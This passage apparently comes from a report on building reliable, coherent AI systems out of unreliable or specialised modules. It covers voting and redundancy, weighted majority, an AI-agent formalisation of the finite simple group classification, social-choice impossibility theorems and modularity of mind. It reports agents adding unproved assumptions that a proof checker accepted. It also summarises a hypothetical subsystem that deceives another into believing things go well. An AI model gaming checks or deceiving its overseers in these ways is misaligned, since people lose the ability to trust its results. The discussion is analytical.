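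In 1991 Hajek and Weller proved that this limit of one sixth is the exact threshold for a large class of circuits with three-input gates. No design in that class can tolerate more noise, whatever its gates compute. In *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, Evans and Schulman (2003) extended the proof to gates with any odd number of inputs. Their formula gives a threshold of 7/30, or about 23%, for gates with five inputs.

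Correcting errors this way can also require many more components. Von Neumann's first complete construction needed components that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled in size with every extra step in the longest chain of operations. A calculation ten steps deep would need about 59,000 components. He called the procedure impractical and developed another, in which a bundle of wires carries each signal and the system repeatedly restores the majority value within the bundle. With enough wires, the designer can make the chance of a wrong result as small as they like.

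The arithmetic of voting is the same whether the parts are circuits or AI models. In 1962, Lyons and Vanderkulk analysed triple redundancy with imperfect voting circuits and noted that each of the three modules could be as large as a complete computer or as small as a gate.

### Condorcet's juries

The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out a more general version for human voters in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that an odd number of voters answer the same yes-or-no question, and that each is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, that chance falls towards zero.

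| Number of voters | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 53% | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 58% | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 74% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The voters don't have to reason. Each could be a one-line rule, such as "predict a price rise if last month was dry", as long as it is right slightly more than half the time. The majority's belief then fits the facts better than any member's, which this report counts as a gain in epistemic rationality. The gain is narrow because the theorem covers one question at a time, and majorities on several connected questions can contradict each other. A majority also cannot respond to an argument unless its members can.

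The group's accuracy depends on each voter having a little information about the right answer, because counting the votes only combines the information they already have. Combining a thousand random guesses would not produce an accurate forecast.

### Errors in common

Independence is the condition that fails most easily in practice. Suppose the importer installs three vision systems that each misjudge a farm 10% of the time, but half of these errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as haze in the shared satellite photographs. Haze affects 5% of farms, and on those the vote is always wrong. On the other farms each system errs about 5.3% of the time, so the vote errs about 0.8% of the time. The total error is about 5.8%, compared with 2.8% if the errors were independent, and adding more vision systems would not bring it below 5%.

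In the worst cases a group is less accurate than its members. Suppose 55% of questions are slightly misleading, and each voter has a 45% chance of getting those right and a 78% chance on the rest. Each voter is then right about 60% of the time overall, as in the middle column of the table. But a very large group gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong and nearly all the others right, so its majority is right only about 45% of the time. This can happen even if the voters err independently on each question, because the same questions mislead all of them.

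Many AI models learn from overlapping text and images, so they are likely to be misled by the same questions. If ten models agree, their answers may amount to ten separate pieces of evidence or to little more than one, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

### Chains

Voting helps when the parts do the same job. In most assembled systems they do different jobs in sequence, each using the previous one's output, so errors accumulate. Von Neumann's formula applies only if the three inputs should agree. When they carry different information, he could guarantee in general only that the output's error is at most ε + 3p. This bound is larger than p, so it grows with each step.

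A reasoner who gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Voting at every step could raise that chance. Three independent reasoners with a perfect vote counter would get a step wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and their chance of completing all 100 steps would be 97%. If the counter failed once in a thousand steps, the chance would be 88%. If it failed once in a hundred steps, as often as each reasoner does, the chance would be about 36%, slightly worse than using one reasoner instead of three.

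So designers who build a long chain of reasoning from unreliable modules need at least one component much more reliable than the rest. That component can also be much simpler, because counting three votes is easier than forecasting a harvest.

### Learning which expert to follow

The jury theorem gives every voter the same weight, although some may be much better than others. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1994) drops both the equal weights and the assumption that voters are independent.

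Suppose 16 programs each predict every evening whether there will be frost that night. The algorithm starts each program with a weight of 1 and follows the prediction with the greater total weight. Each morning, it halves the weight of every program that was wrong.

It is easy to prove that this works. Whenever the system makes a mistake, programs with at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. If there are n programs, the total starts at n, and after M mistakes it is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. Meanwhile the best program, with m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. So

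(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ, and therefore M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

If the best of the 16 programs is wrong on 10 nights out of 1,000, the system is wrong on at most 2.41 × (10 + 4) nights, which rounds down to 33. Nobody needs to know at the start which program is best. This limit holds however the programs' errors are related, even if an opponent chooses the weather to cause as many errors as possible.

The guarantee is only useful if at least one program is good. If the best program is wrong on 400 nights, the bound is 973 mistakes, which is too high to be useful. Versions that choose a program at random in proportion to the weights, and penalise mistakes more gently, reduce the factor of 2.41 to almost 1. The programs also have to forecast the same thing, and the system has to find out the right answer afterwards.

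Weighted majority comes closer to reasoning than a plain vote does, because it responds to evidence. The 16 programs never change, but the whole learns how much weight to give each one. Most people would count that as a small piece of epistemic rationality, which none of the individual programs has.

### Traders who bid at random

In a well-known example from economics, the parts seem to have no intelligence at all. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in experimental markets with programs that made random bids and offers. Each buyer had a private value for a unit of the good, and each seller had a cost. The programs did not learn, remember prices or try to make a profit. In one version, the market did not let them trade at a loss, so buyers could bid only up to their value and sellers could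 ask only for more than their cost.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the total gains from trade as a share of the largest gains possible. With the ban on losses, efficiency was close to 100%, about as high as with human traders. It was much lower without the ban.

For example, a market might have two coffee roasters, who value a sack at $100 and $60, and two growers, whose costs are $40 and $80. The total gain is largest, at $60, if the $100 roaster buys from the $40 grower and the others don't trade. The ban on trading at a loss prevents the $60 roaster from buying from the $80 grower, which would waste $20. It still allows the $100 roaster to buy from the $80 grower and the $60 roaster to buy from the $40 grower. Those trades gain $20 each, so the market would achieve only 67% of the possible gain. But random bidding makes the best match more likely. If one roaster bids anything from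 $0 to $100 and the other anything from $0 to $60, the first bids higher 70% of the time. The $40 grower tends to make the lower offer for the same reason.

Gode and Sunder concluded that a market's rules can partly replace the rationality of the people in it. But Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) showed that the random traders' prices come close to the theoretical equilibrium only when the supply and demand curves have certain shapes. In other markets, the average price differs predictably from the equilibrium, and traders need at least some ability to adapt to reach it. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat (2007) objected that refusing to trade at a loss is a form of individual rationality rather than a feature of the market, so the traders had a little intelligence.

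The second objection is partly about labels, since the software that ran the market in the experiment could enforce the rule for everyone. But wherever one places the rule, much of the result depends on it, and a person who understood trade wrote it. The experiment is good evidence that simple parts can achieve a sophisticated result under well-chosen rules, but it is no evidence that such rules will arise on their own. If one treats the total gain as the market's goal, the result is closer to instrumental rationality than to any other kind. The market has no beliefs, such as a forecast of next year's harvest, that could fit the evidence or fail to.

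### Dozens of agents and a proof checker

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math provided a much larger example. A finite group describes symmetry mathematically, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the basic units from which all the others are built, and the theorem that lists them all is called the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 24 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The new proof is 43.1 million lines long. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checked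 every logical step.

机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, describes a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Some agents divided theorems into smaller ones, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements or merged code.

With a proof checker, a group can succeed even when most of its members fail. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of finding a valid proof of some step. A majority vote would be useless, since most of them would be wrong. But if a checker rejects every invalid proof, the group needs only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, if the attempts are independent. If they are not, shared errors may make all the agents fail, but the system then has no proof rather than a false one.

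Checking also keeps errors from building up in long chains of reasoning. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, described a similar project in which AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Without checking, if each theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right and the final result depended on them all, the whole proof would have only about a 5% chance of being right. Human experts face the same difficulty. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published one. In one of them, John Walter had assumed in 1986 that a certain operation never leads out of a family of groups, but an agent found a case in which it does.

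The checker has to be very reliable for this to work. If 5% of proposed answers are right and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about 84% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, only about 34% of the accepted answers are right.

Even a perfect proof checker does not ensure that the agents proved the intended statement. 机器之心 reports that early in the project agents kept adding assumptions that nobody had proved. Lean accepted the proofs because the reasoning from those assumptions was valid, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example of a misstated theorem. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because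 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

However, people still need to read much less than the whole proof. By Xena's count, the statement Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, so a mathematician who wants to know exactly what it means can ignore the other 43 million lines.

The case is strong evidence that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole, but weaker evidence that parts that do not reason can make a whole that does, because the agents ran on modern AI models, which can solve hard mathematical problems alone. Only Lean's kernel clearly doesn't reason about groups. It compares strings of symbols with a fixed set of rules, and this checking makes the result reliable. People also contributed a great deal, and Cureton and colleagues credit 31 of them. On 13 October, the project finished only one milestone, although dozens of agents were still producing code. It recovered after Axiom divided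 the remaining problems into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the theorem they needed. Adding more agents would probably have helped less.

### Specialists in different fields

All these successes depend on some way to compare what the parts produce. Voting requires the parts to answer the same question and make largely independent errors. Weighted majority doesn't require independence, but the parts must still answer the same question, and the correct answer must later become known so that they can be scored. Random traders have a common scale, the price. Axiom's agents could work on different problems because a reliable check applied to them all. The modules of an assembled system often have no shared question, scale or check. For example, a vision system and a letter-writing model can't vote because they don't answer the same question.

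Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) that he usually imagined a general AI might arise as a network of specialists, but had begun to doubt that very different specialists would be easy to connect. A reader commented that weighted majority is already an optimal way to combine experts. The reply was that the challenge lies in combining algorithms from different areas, such as a social bot and a stock market predictor. Another commenter gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. Separate experts can advise on charming royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew, but somebody still has to decide how much time to spend on each.

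Armstrong used a toy model to show what might go wrong. Each system has a score from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. A system that is hopeless at anything is therefore weak overall, which should favour generalists. But he supposed that specialists might be easier to build, so that the first three systems below take equal effort, and that joining two specialists might damage both:

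| System | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Even generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial generalist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Spatial specialist | 5, 100, 5 | 2,500 |
| The two specialists joined, on Armstrong's figures | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |
| The two specialists joined without any loss | 100, 100, 5 | 50,000 |

By Armstrong's figures, the joined system is weaker than either part and has less than a twentieth of the power it would have if nothing were lost.

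The model illustrates the worry but gives little reason to believe it. Armstrong chose the figure of 21 and said only that such a result "doesn't seem impossible". The conclusion is sensitive to that choice, because the joined system beats the specialists once its two main scores exceed about 22.4. Averaging the specialists' scores would give 52.5 for each and a power of about 13,800. The scores would fall as low as 21 only if the specialists interfered with each other, as Armstrong imagined might happen inside one brain. Modules that run separately and exchange messages don't have that problem. A router that sent every social task to one module and every spatial task to the other would keep both scores at 100, at least for tasks that belong entirely to one field.

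His objection is strongest for tasks that span several fields. As someone in the discussion argued, there is in principle only one field, since any prediction problem can be turned into predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, but this doesn't help the stock market predictor with a conversation. A more practical suggestion was that specialists should report more uncertainty the further a question lies from their own area. *Using and Combining Predictors That Specialize* (Freund et al., 1997) develops this idea by extending weighted majority to experts who may decline to answer. The method can work out which experts to follow on each question, but it still needs at least one who can answer the whole question.

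Since 2014, general models have become the strongest AI systems, which counts against Armstrong's broader suggestion that generalists might always be feeble compared with specialists. Their developers mostly avoided the problem of joining specialists by training one network on everything, so we can learn little from their success about how hard that problem is.

The coffee system partly solves this problem by converting everything into money. Its modules estimate the tonnes lost to frost, use that loss to forecast prices, and use the forecast to calculate the cost of each purchasing schedule, so the planner can compare options that involve weather, shipping and trade. The importer's staff had to choose those conversions, and anything they left out has no effect on the plan. If a grower writes that the village will sell to someone else unless the importer pays by June, the threat won't affect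 the plan until somebody assigns it a dollar value.

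## Can rational parts make an irrational whole?

A common currency lets the coffee system compare frost with freight charges, but it doesn't make the modules agree. Even if every module is coherent, the rule that combines their outputs can leave the system with contradictory beliefs, or with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Economists and philosophers have proved several theorems about such rules. Most of the theorems are about voters, so whether they apply to an AI system depends on which of their assumptions hold for its modules.

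### Three consistent modules and one contradiction

By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority can be more accurate than any of its members on a single question, but connected questions are harder. Suppose the importer installs three forecasting modules, and the controller adopts the majority's answer to every question. The importer wants to buy early only if Brazil's harvest will be short and demand will stay high.

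| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | true | true | true |
| Module 2 | true | false | false |
| Module 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each module's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers are inconsistent because it accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true. Whether the system buys early depends on which columns the controller reads.

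Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. A court may have to hold a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and its judges can split the same way the modules do. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma and describe a more extreme case. Three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should make the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each employee doubts a different claim, so each claim has a two-to-one majority in its favour, yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

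Other rules have the same flaw as majority voting. List and Pettit proved that no rule can always turn coherent individual judgments into coherent collective ones while meeting three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts any combination of judgments, provided that each individual's judgments are coherent.
- **Anonymity:** the result stays the same if individuals exchange their sets of judgments.
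- **Systematicity:** the verdict on each proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

Here, a set of judgments is coherent if it contains either the proposition or its negation, but not both, for every proposition at issue. It must also contain whatever follows from its other members. The theorem requires at least two individuals and a list of questions that includes P, Q and "P and Q".

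Most of the proof is in the table above, where P, Q and "not both" have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity make the verdict depend only on the number of supporters, so the rule must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q", because it has to accept either "not both" or its negation. But P follows from "P and Q", and the rule has rejected P.

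An engineer can avoid the problem by giving up a condition, usually systematicity. The modules then vote only on P and Q, and the controller works out the rest. In the table, the system would buy early. The result is always consistent, but it depends on which propositions the engineer treats as premises. If the modules voted on Q and on "P and Q" instead, the system would have to conclude that P is false. The method can also overrule a view that everyone shares, as it would with the three employees.

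The engineer could also let one module decide everything, but that would waste what the others have learned. Or the system could accept only statements backed by a large enough majority. With three propositions at issue, List and Pettit's safe threshold is more than two thirds, so all three modules would have to agree. They don't all agree on any statement in the table, so the system would reach no conclusions and could not act.

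### A cycle that a trader can exploit

Preferences can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose three modules rank suppliers in Brazil, Colombia and Ethiopia, each by a single standard:

| Module | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Brazil | Colombia | Ethiopia |
| Quality | Colombia | Ethiopia | Brazil |
| Delivery time | Ethiopia | Brazil | Colombia |

Of three modules, two rank Brazil above Colombia, two rank Colombia above Ethiopia, and two rank Ethiopia above Brazil, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in 1785.

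Now suppose the importer holds a contract for Ethiopian coffee, and the controller accepts any exchange that most modules favour. A trader offers to swap the contract for a Colombian one for a $500 fee, which is too small to change any module's ranking. The cost and quality modules approve. The trader then offers to swap the Colombian contract for a Brazilian one for another $500, and the cost and delivery modules approve. Finally, the trader offers to swap the Brazilian contract for the original Ethiopian one for $500 more, and the quality and delivery modules approve. The importer now has the contract it started with and $1,500 less. One round a week would cost it $78,000 a year. No module would have accepted all three exchanges on its own, since each voted against one of them.

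A controller that remembered its past contracts could stop after one round. But a cycle causes trouble even when nobody exploits it. Suppose the controller compares two suppliers and then compares the winner with the third. The supplier left until last always wins, so a programmer who listed Brazil, Colombia and Ethiopia alphabetically would have chosen Ethiopia without knowing it.

With three modules and three options, cycles are fairly rare. Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one, so if the rankings were random, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18. The chance rises with the number of options.

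### What Arrow's theorem leaves a designer to choose

No other way of combining rankings avoids cycles without a serious drawback, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns several rankings into one. No rule can meet all five if there are more than two options.

| Condition | What it requires | What dropping it costs |
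|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of rankings | An unexpected ranking may bring back the cycle |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | The system may go in circles, or several modules may each hold a veto |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | If every module ranks x above y, so does the system | The system may choose an option that is worse by every module's standard |
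| No dictator | No module's strict preferences always prevail | Other modules count only where the dictator is indifferent |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of x and y depends only on how the modules rank x and y | A change in how modules rank other options can reverse x and y |

For some questions, a designer can give up the unrestricted domain and lose little. Suppose the modules disagree about how much coffee to buy. One favours 100 tonnes, another 200 and another 300, and each likes an amount less the further it is above or below that module's favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a proper ranking with the middle voter's favourite first, so the system would buy 200 tonnes. Voting on the three suppliers produced a cycle because the modules do not judge suppliers by their places on one common scale.

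Many voting systems give up independence instead. In the Borda count, each voter gives the most points to its first choice and fewer to each choice below it. The encyclopedia gives an example with four options, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two voters rank B first and A second, while the third ranks A first and B second, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the third voter moves B to last place, A wins by 10 to 9, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. A human voter might do this on purpose. Nothing would lead a program that sorts suppliers by price to do it, but a module could learn to if its training rewarded it for getting its first choice.

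Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they cannot take into account that two options differ greatly on one module's measure and only slightly on another's. A designer can supply that information as numerical scores, but Amartya Sen found that scores do not remove the impossibility unless they are comparable between voters. For example, scores of 8 for quality and 8 for speed do not help until somebody decides how much speed is worth a given amount of quality.

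### Harsanyi's weighted sum

If such comparisons are available, coherence is easy to achieve, and a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes what the result must look like. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for AI systems with several objectives. Suppose that each part chooses among gambles as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and so does the whole. Suppose also that whenever every part is indifferent between two gambles, the whole is too. Then the utility of the whole is a weighted sum of the utilities of its parts, plus a constant:

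U(x) = c + w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

If the whole must also share the parts' unanimous preferences, none of the weights needs to be negative.

An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose a system has two modules, one scoring cost and the other quality, and judges each outcome by the lower of the two scores. It can choose a contract that is certain to score 0.4 on both, or a gamble that gives one module 1 and the other 0, with each equally likely to get the 1. Both modules prefer the gamble because it gives each an expected score of 0.5. But the lower score in the gamble is always 0, so the system chooses the contract against both modules' preferences. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about how an AI should combine everyone's preferences, uses this kind of result to argue that people who dislike adding up utilities should accept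 it.

The weighted sum removes the cycle among the suppliers. Suppose the modules score them as follows, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| | Brazil | Colombia | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Quality | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delivery time | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 1.6 | **1.7** | 1.5 |
| **Total, cost counted twice** | **2.6** | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| **Total, delivery counted twice** | 2.2 | 1.7 | **2.5** |

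Every choice of weights gives a coherent ranking, but which of the three suppliers wins depends on the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem does not determine them. "Equal" weights have no meaning until someone fixes the scales, because multiplying one module's scores by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes a similar point. According to Mongin (1994), Sen also objected that a proper foundation for adding utilities should let people specify the utilities independently of the weights.

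One proposal is to score each module's worst option 0 and its best 1, as in the table, and then add the scores. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives this method by weakening one of Arrow's requirements. In one version, the scales depend on the options currently available, so a new option can change how the system ranks the others. Suppose a Hawaiian supplier joins the list. Its price exceeds Ethiopia's by as much as Ethiopia's exceeds Brazil's, and it is neither best nor worst in quality or delivery time. On the new cost scale, Colombia scores 0.85 and Ethiopia 0.5. With equal weights, Ethiopia's total rises to 2.0 and Colombia's to 1.85, so the system switches from Colombia to Ethiopia because of a supplier it would never use. In the other version, the scales depend on every option that could ever arise. That avoids the switch, but somebody has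 to list those options in advance.

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the parts to agree on the probabilities of events. If the cost module and the delivery module assign different probabilities to a port strike, there may be no weighted sum that is consistent with both.

Differences in patience cause another problem. Pitis describes an agent that adds up the values of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth.

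| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same figures and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, the worst plan on the list. Each objective on its own is consistent over time. Pitis proved that a system combining objectives with different discount rates cannot both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and stick to its plans unless it keeps some record of the past. A system with a record of yesterday's play can withhold the reward for playing again.

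In the coffee system, the staff set the weights whenever they put a dollar value on a day's delay or a better grade of bean. For an AI that serves many people, choosing the weights is a moral and political question. Writers on AI alignment often cite Harsanyi's theorem to argue that such an AI should maximise a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) replies that other rules may often work better in practice, even for people who accept the sum as an ideal.

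### Committees with a veto

If the coffee system had required all three modules to approve each exchange, the trader would have earned nothing, because one module opposed each exchange. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth develops this idea in *Why Subagents?*. Several well-known arguments conclude that a system must either act as if it maximises a utility function or waste resources. Wentworth describes a committee that seems to do neither. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change, so the committee keeps whichever topping it already has. Its preferences are incomplete because it neither ranks one topping above the other nor is indifferent between them. An indifferent committee would swap back and forth for free.

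Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as those preferences contain no cycles. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and a change goes through only if it makes no member worse off. A market of traders works like this, because nobody accepts a trade that makes them worse off. One reader objected that such a representation is easy to construct. Incomplete preferences alone are therefore weak evidence that a mind contains competing agents.

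About four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that these committees waste nothing. The example in *Why Not Subagents?* involves two people, John and David, who give the toppings these values:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David the second, so John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they agree in advance not to use these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. John then averages 2 and David 2.5, so both gain. Their combined preferences are now complete, and they act like a single agent with a utility function. If one kind of offer were more common, they could balance the deal by making each promise apply only with some probability.

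Wentworth acknowledges weak points in the argument. It assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. Modules can't make such an agreement themselves, but an engineer can change the rule that combines them. Until someone does, a system with vetoes can be safe from the trader and still miss changes that would be improvements by every module's standards.

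### Parts that pursue their own targets

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of how agents can reason about a world that contains them, calls the task of ensuring that an agent's parts do not work against each other "subsystem alignment". No voting rule can solve this problem. For example, a system for building houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. The system needs stairs only as part of a house, but a sufficiently powerful stair-builder might take wood from the walls.

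Giving every part the goal of the whole would defeat the purpose of dividing up the task, which was to give each part a smaller problem. A stair-builder that had to weigh everything about the house would face the whole house-builder's problem. So each part gets a simpler target that usually correlates with the real one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts to make things go well according to those beliefs. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the belief-forming part, its easiest way to succeed may be to deceive that part into believing things are going well.

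They admit that it is "not particularly realistic" to treat such parts as agents with goals of their own. But a milder version of the problem doesn't require agents. Suppose ten suppliers all charge $3,000 a tonne, and an estimator is equally likely to be $100 too high or $100 too low on each, independently. The planner picks the lowest estimate, and the chance that at least one of the ten is too low is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. So the system nearly always predicts a price of $2,900 and pays $3,000. The estimator is right on average and the planner correctly finds the cheapest option on its list, but together they produce a belief that is almost always false. A more thorough planner would search more suppliers and find even more of the estimator's mistakes.

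Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might be manageable when people design every part and choose its target. They worry more about parts found by a search, such as trained neural networks. A training process that selects for good pizza might produce a system that aims to knead dough. It would make good pizza during training, but might behave differently in a kitchen that rewarded kneading for its own sake.

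### When every part gains

Some combinations leave every part better off by its own standard. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) try to work out when this is possible. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and assume that it favours the outcomes it makes likely, with an outcome's value to the agent being the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1 across outcomes. An agent is "compositional" if its expected value under the combined distribution is at least as high as under its own.

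Suppose two modules with equal weights choose suppliers with these probabilities:

| | Brazil | Colombia | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Module 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Combined | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |

Module 1's expected value rises from −0.358 to −0.318, and by symmetry so does module 2's. Both gain because the combination moves probability from the options they disagree about to the one they both favour. If the controller averaged the two distributions, each module's expected value would fall to about −0.445. Lee and colleagues proved that averaging, which amounts to picking one agent at random and letting it decide, can never benefit some agents without harming others.

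With only two outcomes, their method of combining can't benefit every module either. Suppose module 1 buys with probability x₁ and module 2 with a higher probability x₂. The combined probability lies between them, so it is an increase for module 1 and a decrease for module 2. Module 1 gains only if it favours buying, so x₁ must be above one half. Module 2 gains only if it favours not buying, so x₂ must be below one half. Since x₂ is larger than x₁, they can't both gain.

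With three outcomes, every agent in a group can benefit, but this isn't guaranteed. Some groups of agents are incompatible under every choice of weights. Even when an agent gains by joining a group, the smaller agents that make up that agent may still lose.

"Benefit" here depends little on accuracy. If the percentages were forecasts of which country will have the best harvest, both modules would count as benefiting from a more confident forecast, whether or not the evidence supported it. Lee and colleagues also warn that their results need not correspond to identifiable parts of any real network. The theorems are therefore better evidence about when a group of agents could be stable than about whether a given AI system contains one.

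### Modules are not voters

The theorems of Arrow and of List and Pettit apply even if the voters don't want anything. A program that sorts suppliers by price produces a ranking, and if three programs sort by different criteria, a majority vote among them can produce a cycle. Kenneth May used the same idea in 1954 to explain why one person's preferences sometimes form a cycle. Someone who prefers whichever option is better by more criteria is in effect holding a vote among the criteria.

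But the conditions have a different justification when the voters are modules. A committee has moral reasons to treat its members equally and to have no dictator, but these reasons don't apply to a price predictor, which isn't wronged by being ignored. In the original coffee system, the planner is a dictator over purchases because its ranking by cost always prevails, which is one reason the system doesn't cycle among options.

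The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to a person's moral values because a value, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way. A rule for combining values therefore need not handle every possible combination of rankings. A fixed test such as "cheapest first" is like a value in this respect. A trained module is more like a voter, since it may rank the same three suppliers differently after each new satellite image or software update. The system's designers can seldom list in advance all the rankings it will have to combine.

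Harsanyi's theorem is harder to apply, because a program that only sorts prices has no preferences between gambles and therefore no utility function to add. The staff would have to write one for it, so respecting the modules' unanimous preferences would mean respecting preferences the staff had chosen.

Modules that answer different questions can't settle on an answer by voting, but they can still contradict each other, as the vision system and the market predictor did about the size of the harvest. The impossibility theorems are about fixed rules that turn one round of answers into a verdict. The controller could instead send the vision system's report to the predictor and request a new forecast. That would remove the contradiction if the predictor can use the report and somebody has built the connection.

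## What does the human mind show about minds made of specialised parts?

If the human mind consists of specialised parts, it is a working example of an assembled system that is fairly rational. People can connect a report of frost with a price forecast, for example, although nobody designed the links between their perception and their planning. But psychologists disagree about how specialised the parts are and whether those parts do the reasoning.

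### Encapsulated modules and open-ended beliefs

Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, which shaped the debate, describes a module as a system that handles one narrow subject quickly and automatically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a module's most important feature is informational encapsulation, which means it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes its input. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the belief that they are equal doesn't affect the process that produces the appearance. The coffee system's market predictor is also encapsulated, because it never receives the satellite images.

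Fodor thought that perception and language rely on encapsulated systems, which have no access to the rest of a person's beliefs, but that general belief formation cannot work this way. One reason is that any belief may bear on any other. A coffee buyer might doubt a harvest report after remembering that the grower who signed it was at a wedding abroad that week, and no designer would have listed weddings as relevant to harvests. The other reason is that how well the evidence supports a belief depends partly on the person's beliefs as a whole, for instance on which conclusion would keep them simplest.

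Fodor modelled this kind of thinking on science, where evidence from one field can overturn a theory in another. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, objects that scientists make such connections over years, with colleagues and written records, whereas a person usually forms a belief alone in seconds. This is a fair objection to the idea that people consult everything they believe, but Fodor's argument depends only on the weaker claim that people can draw on information from unexpected sources, which they clearly can.

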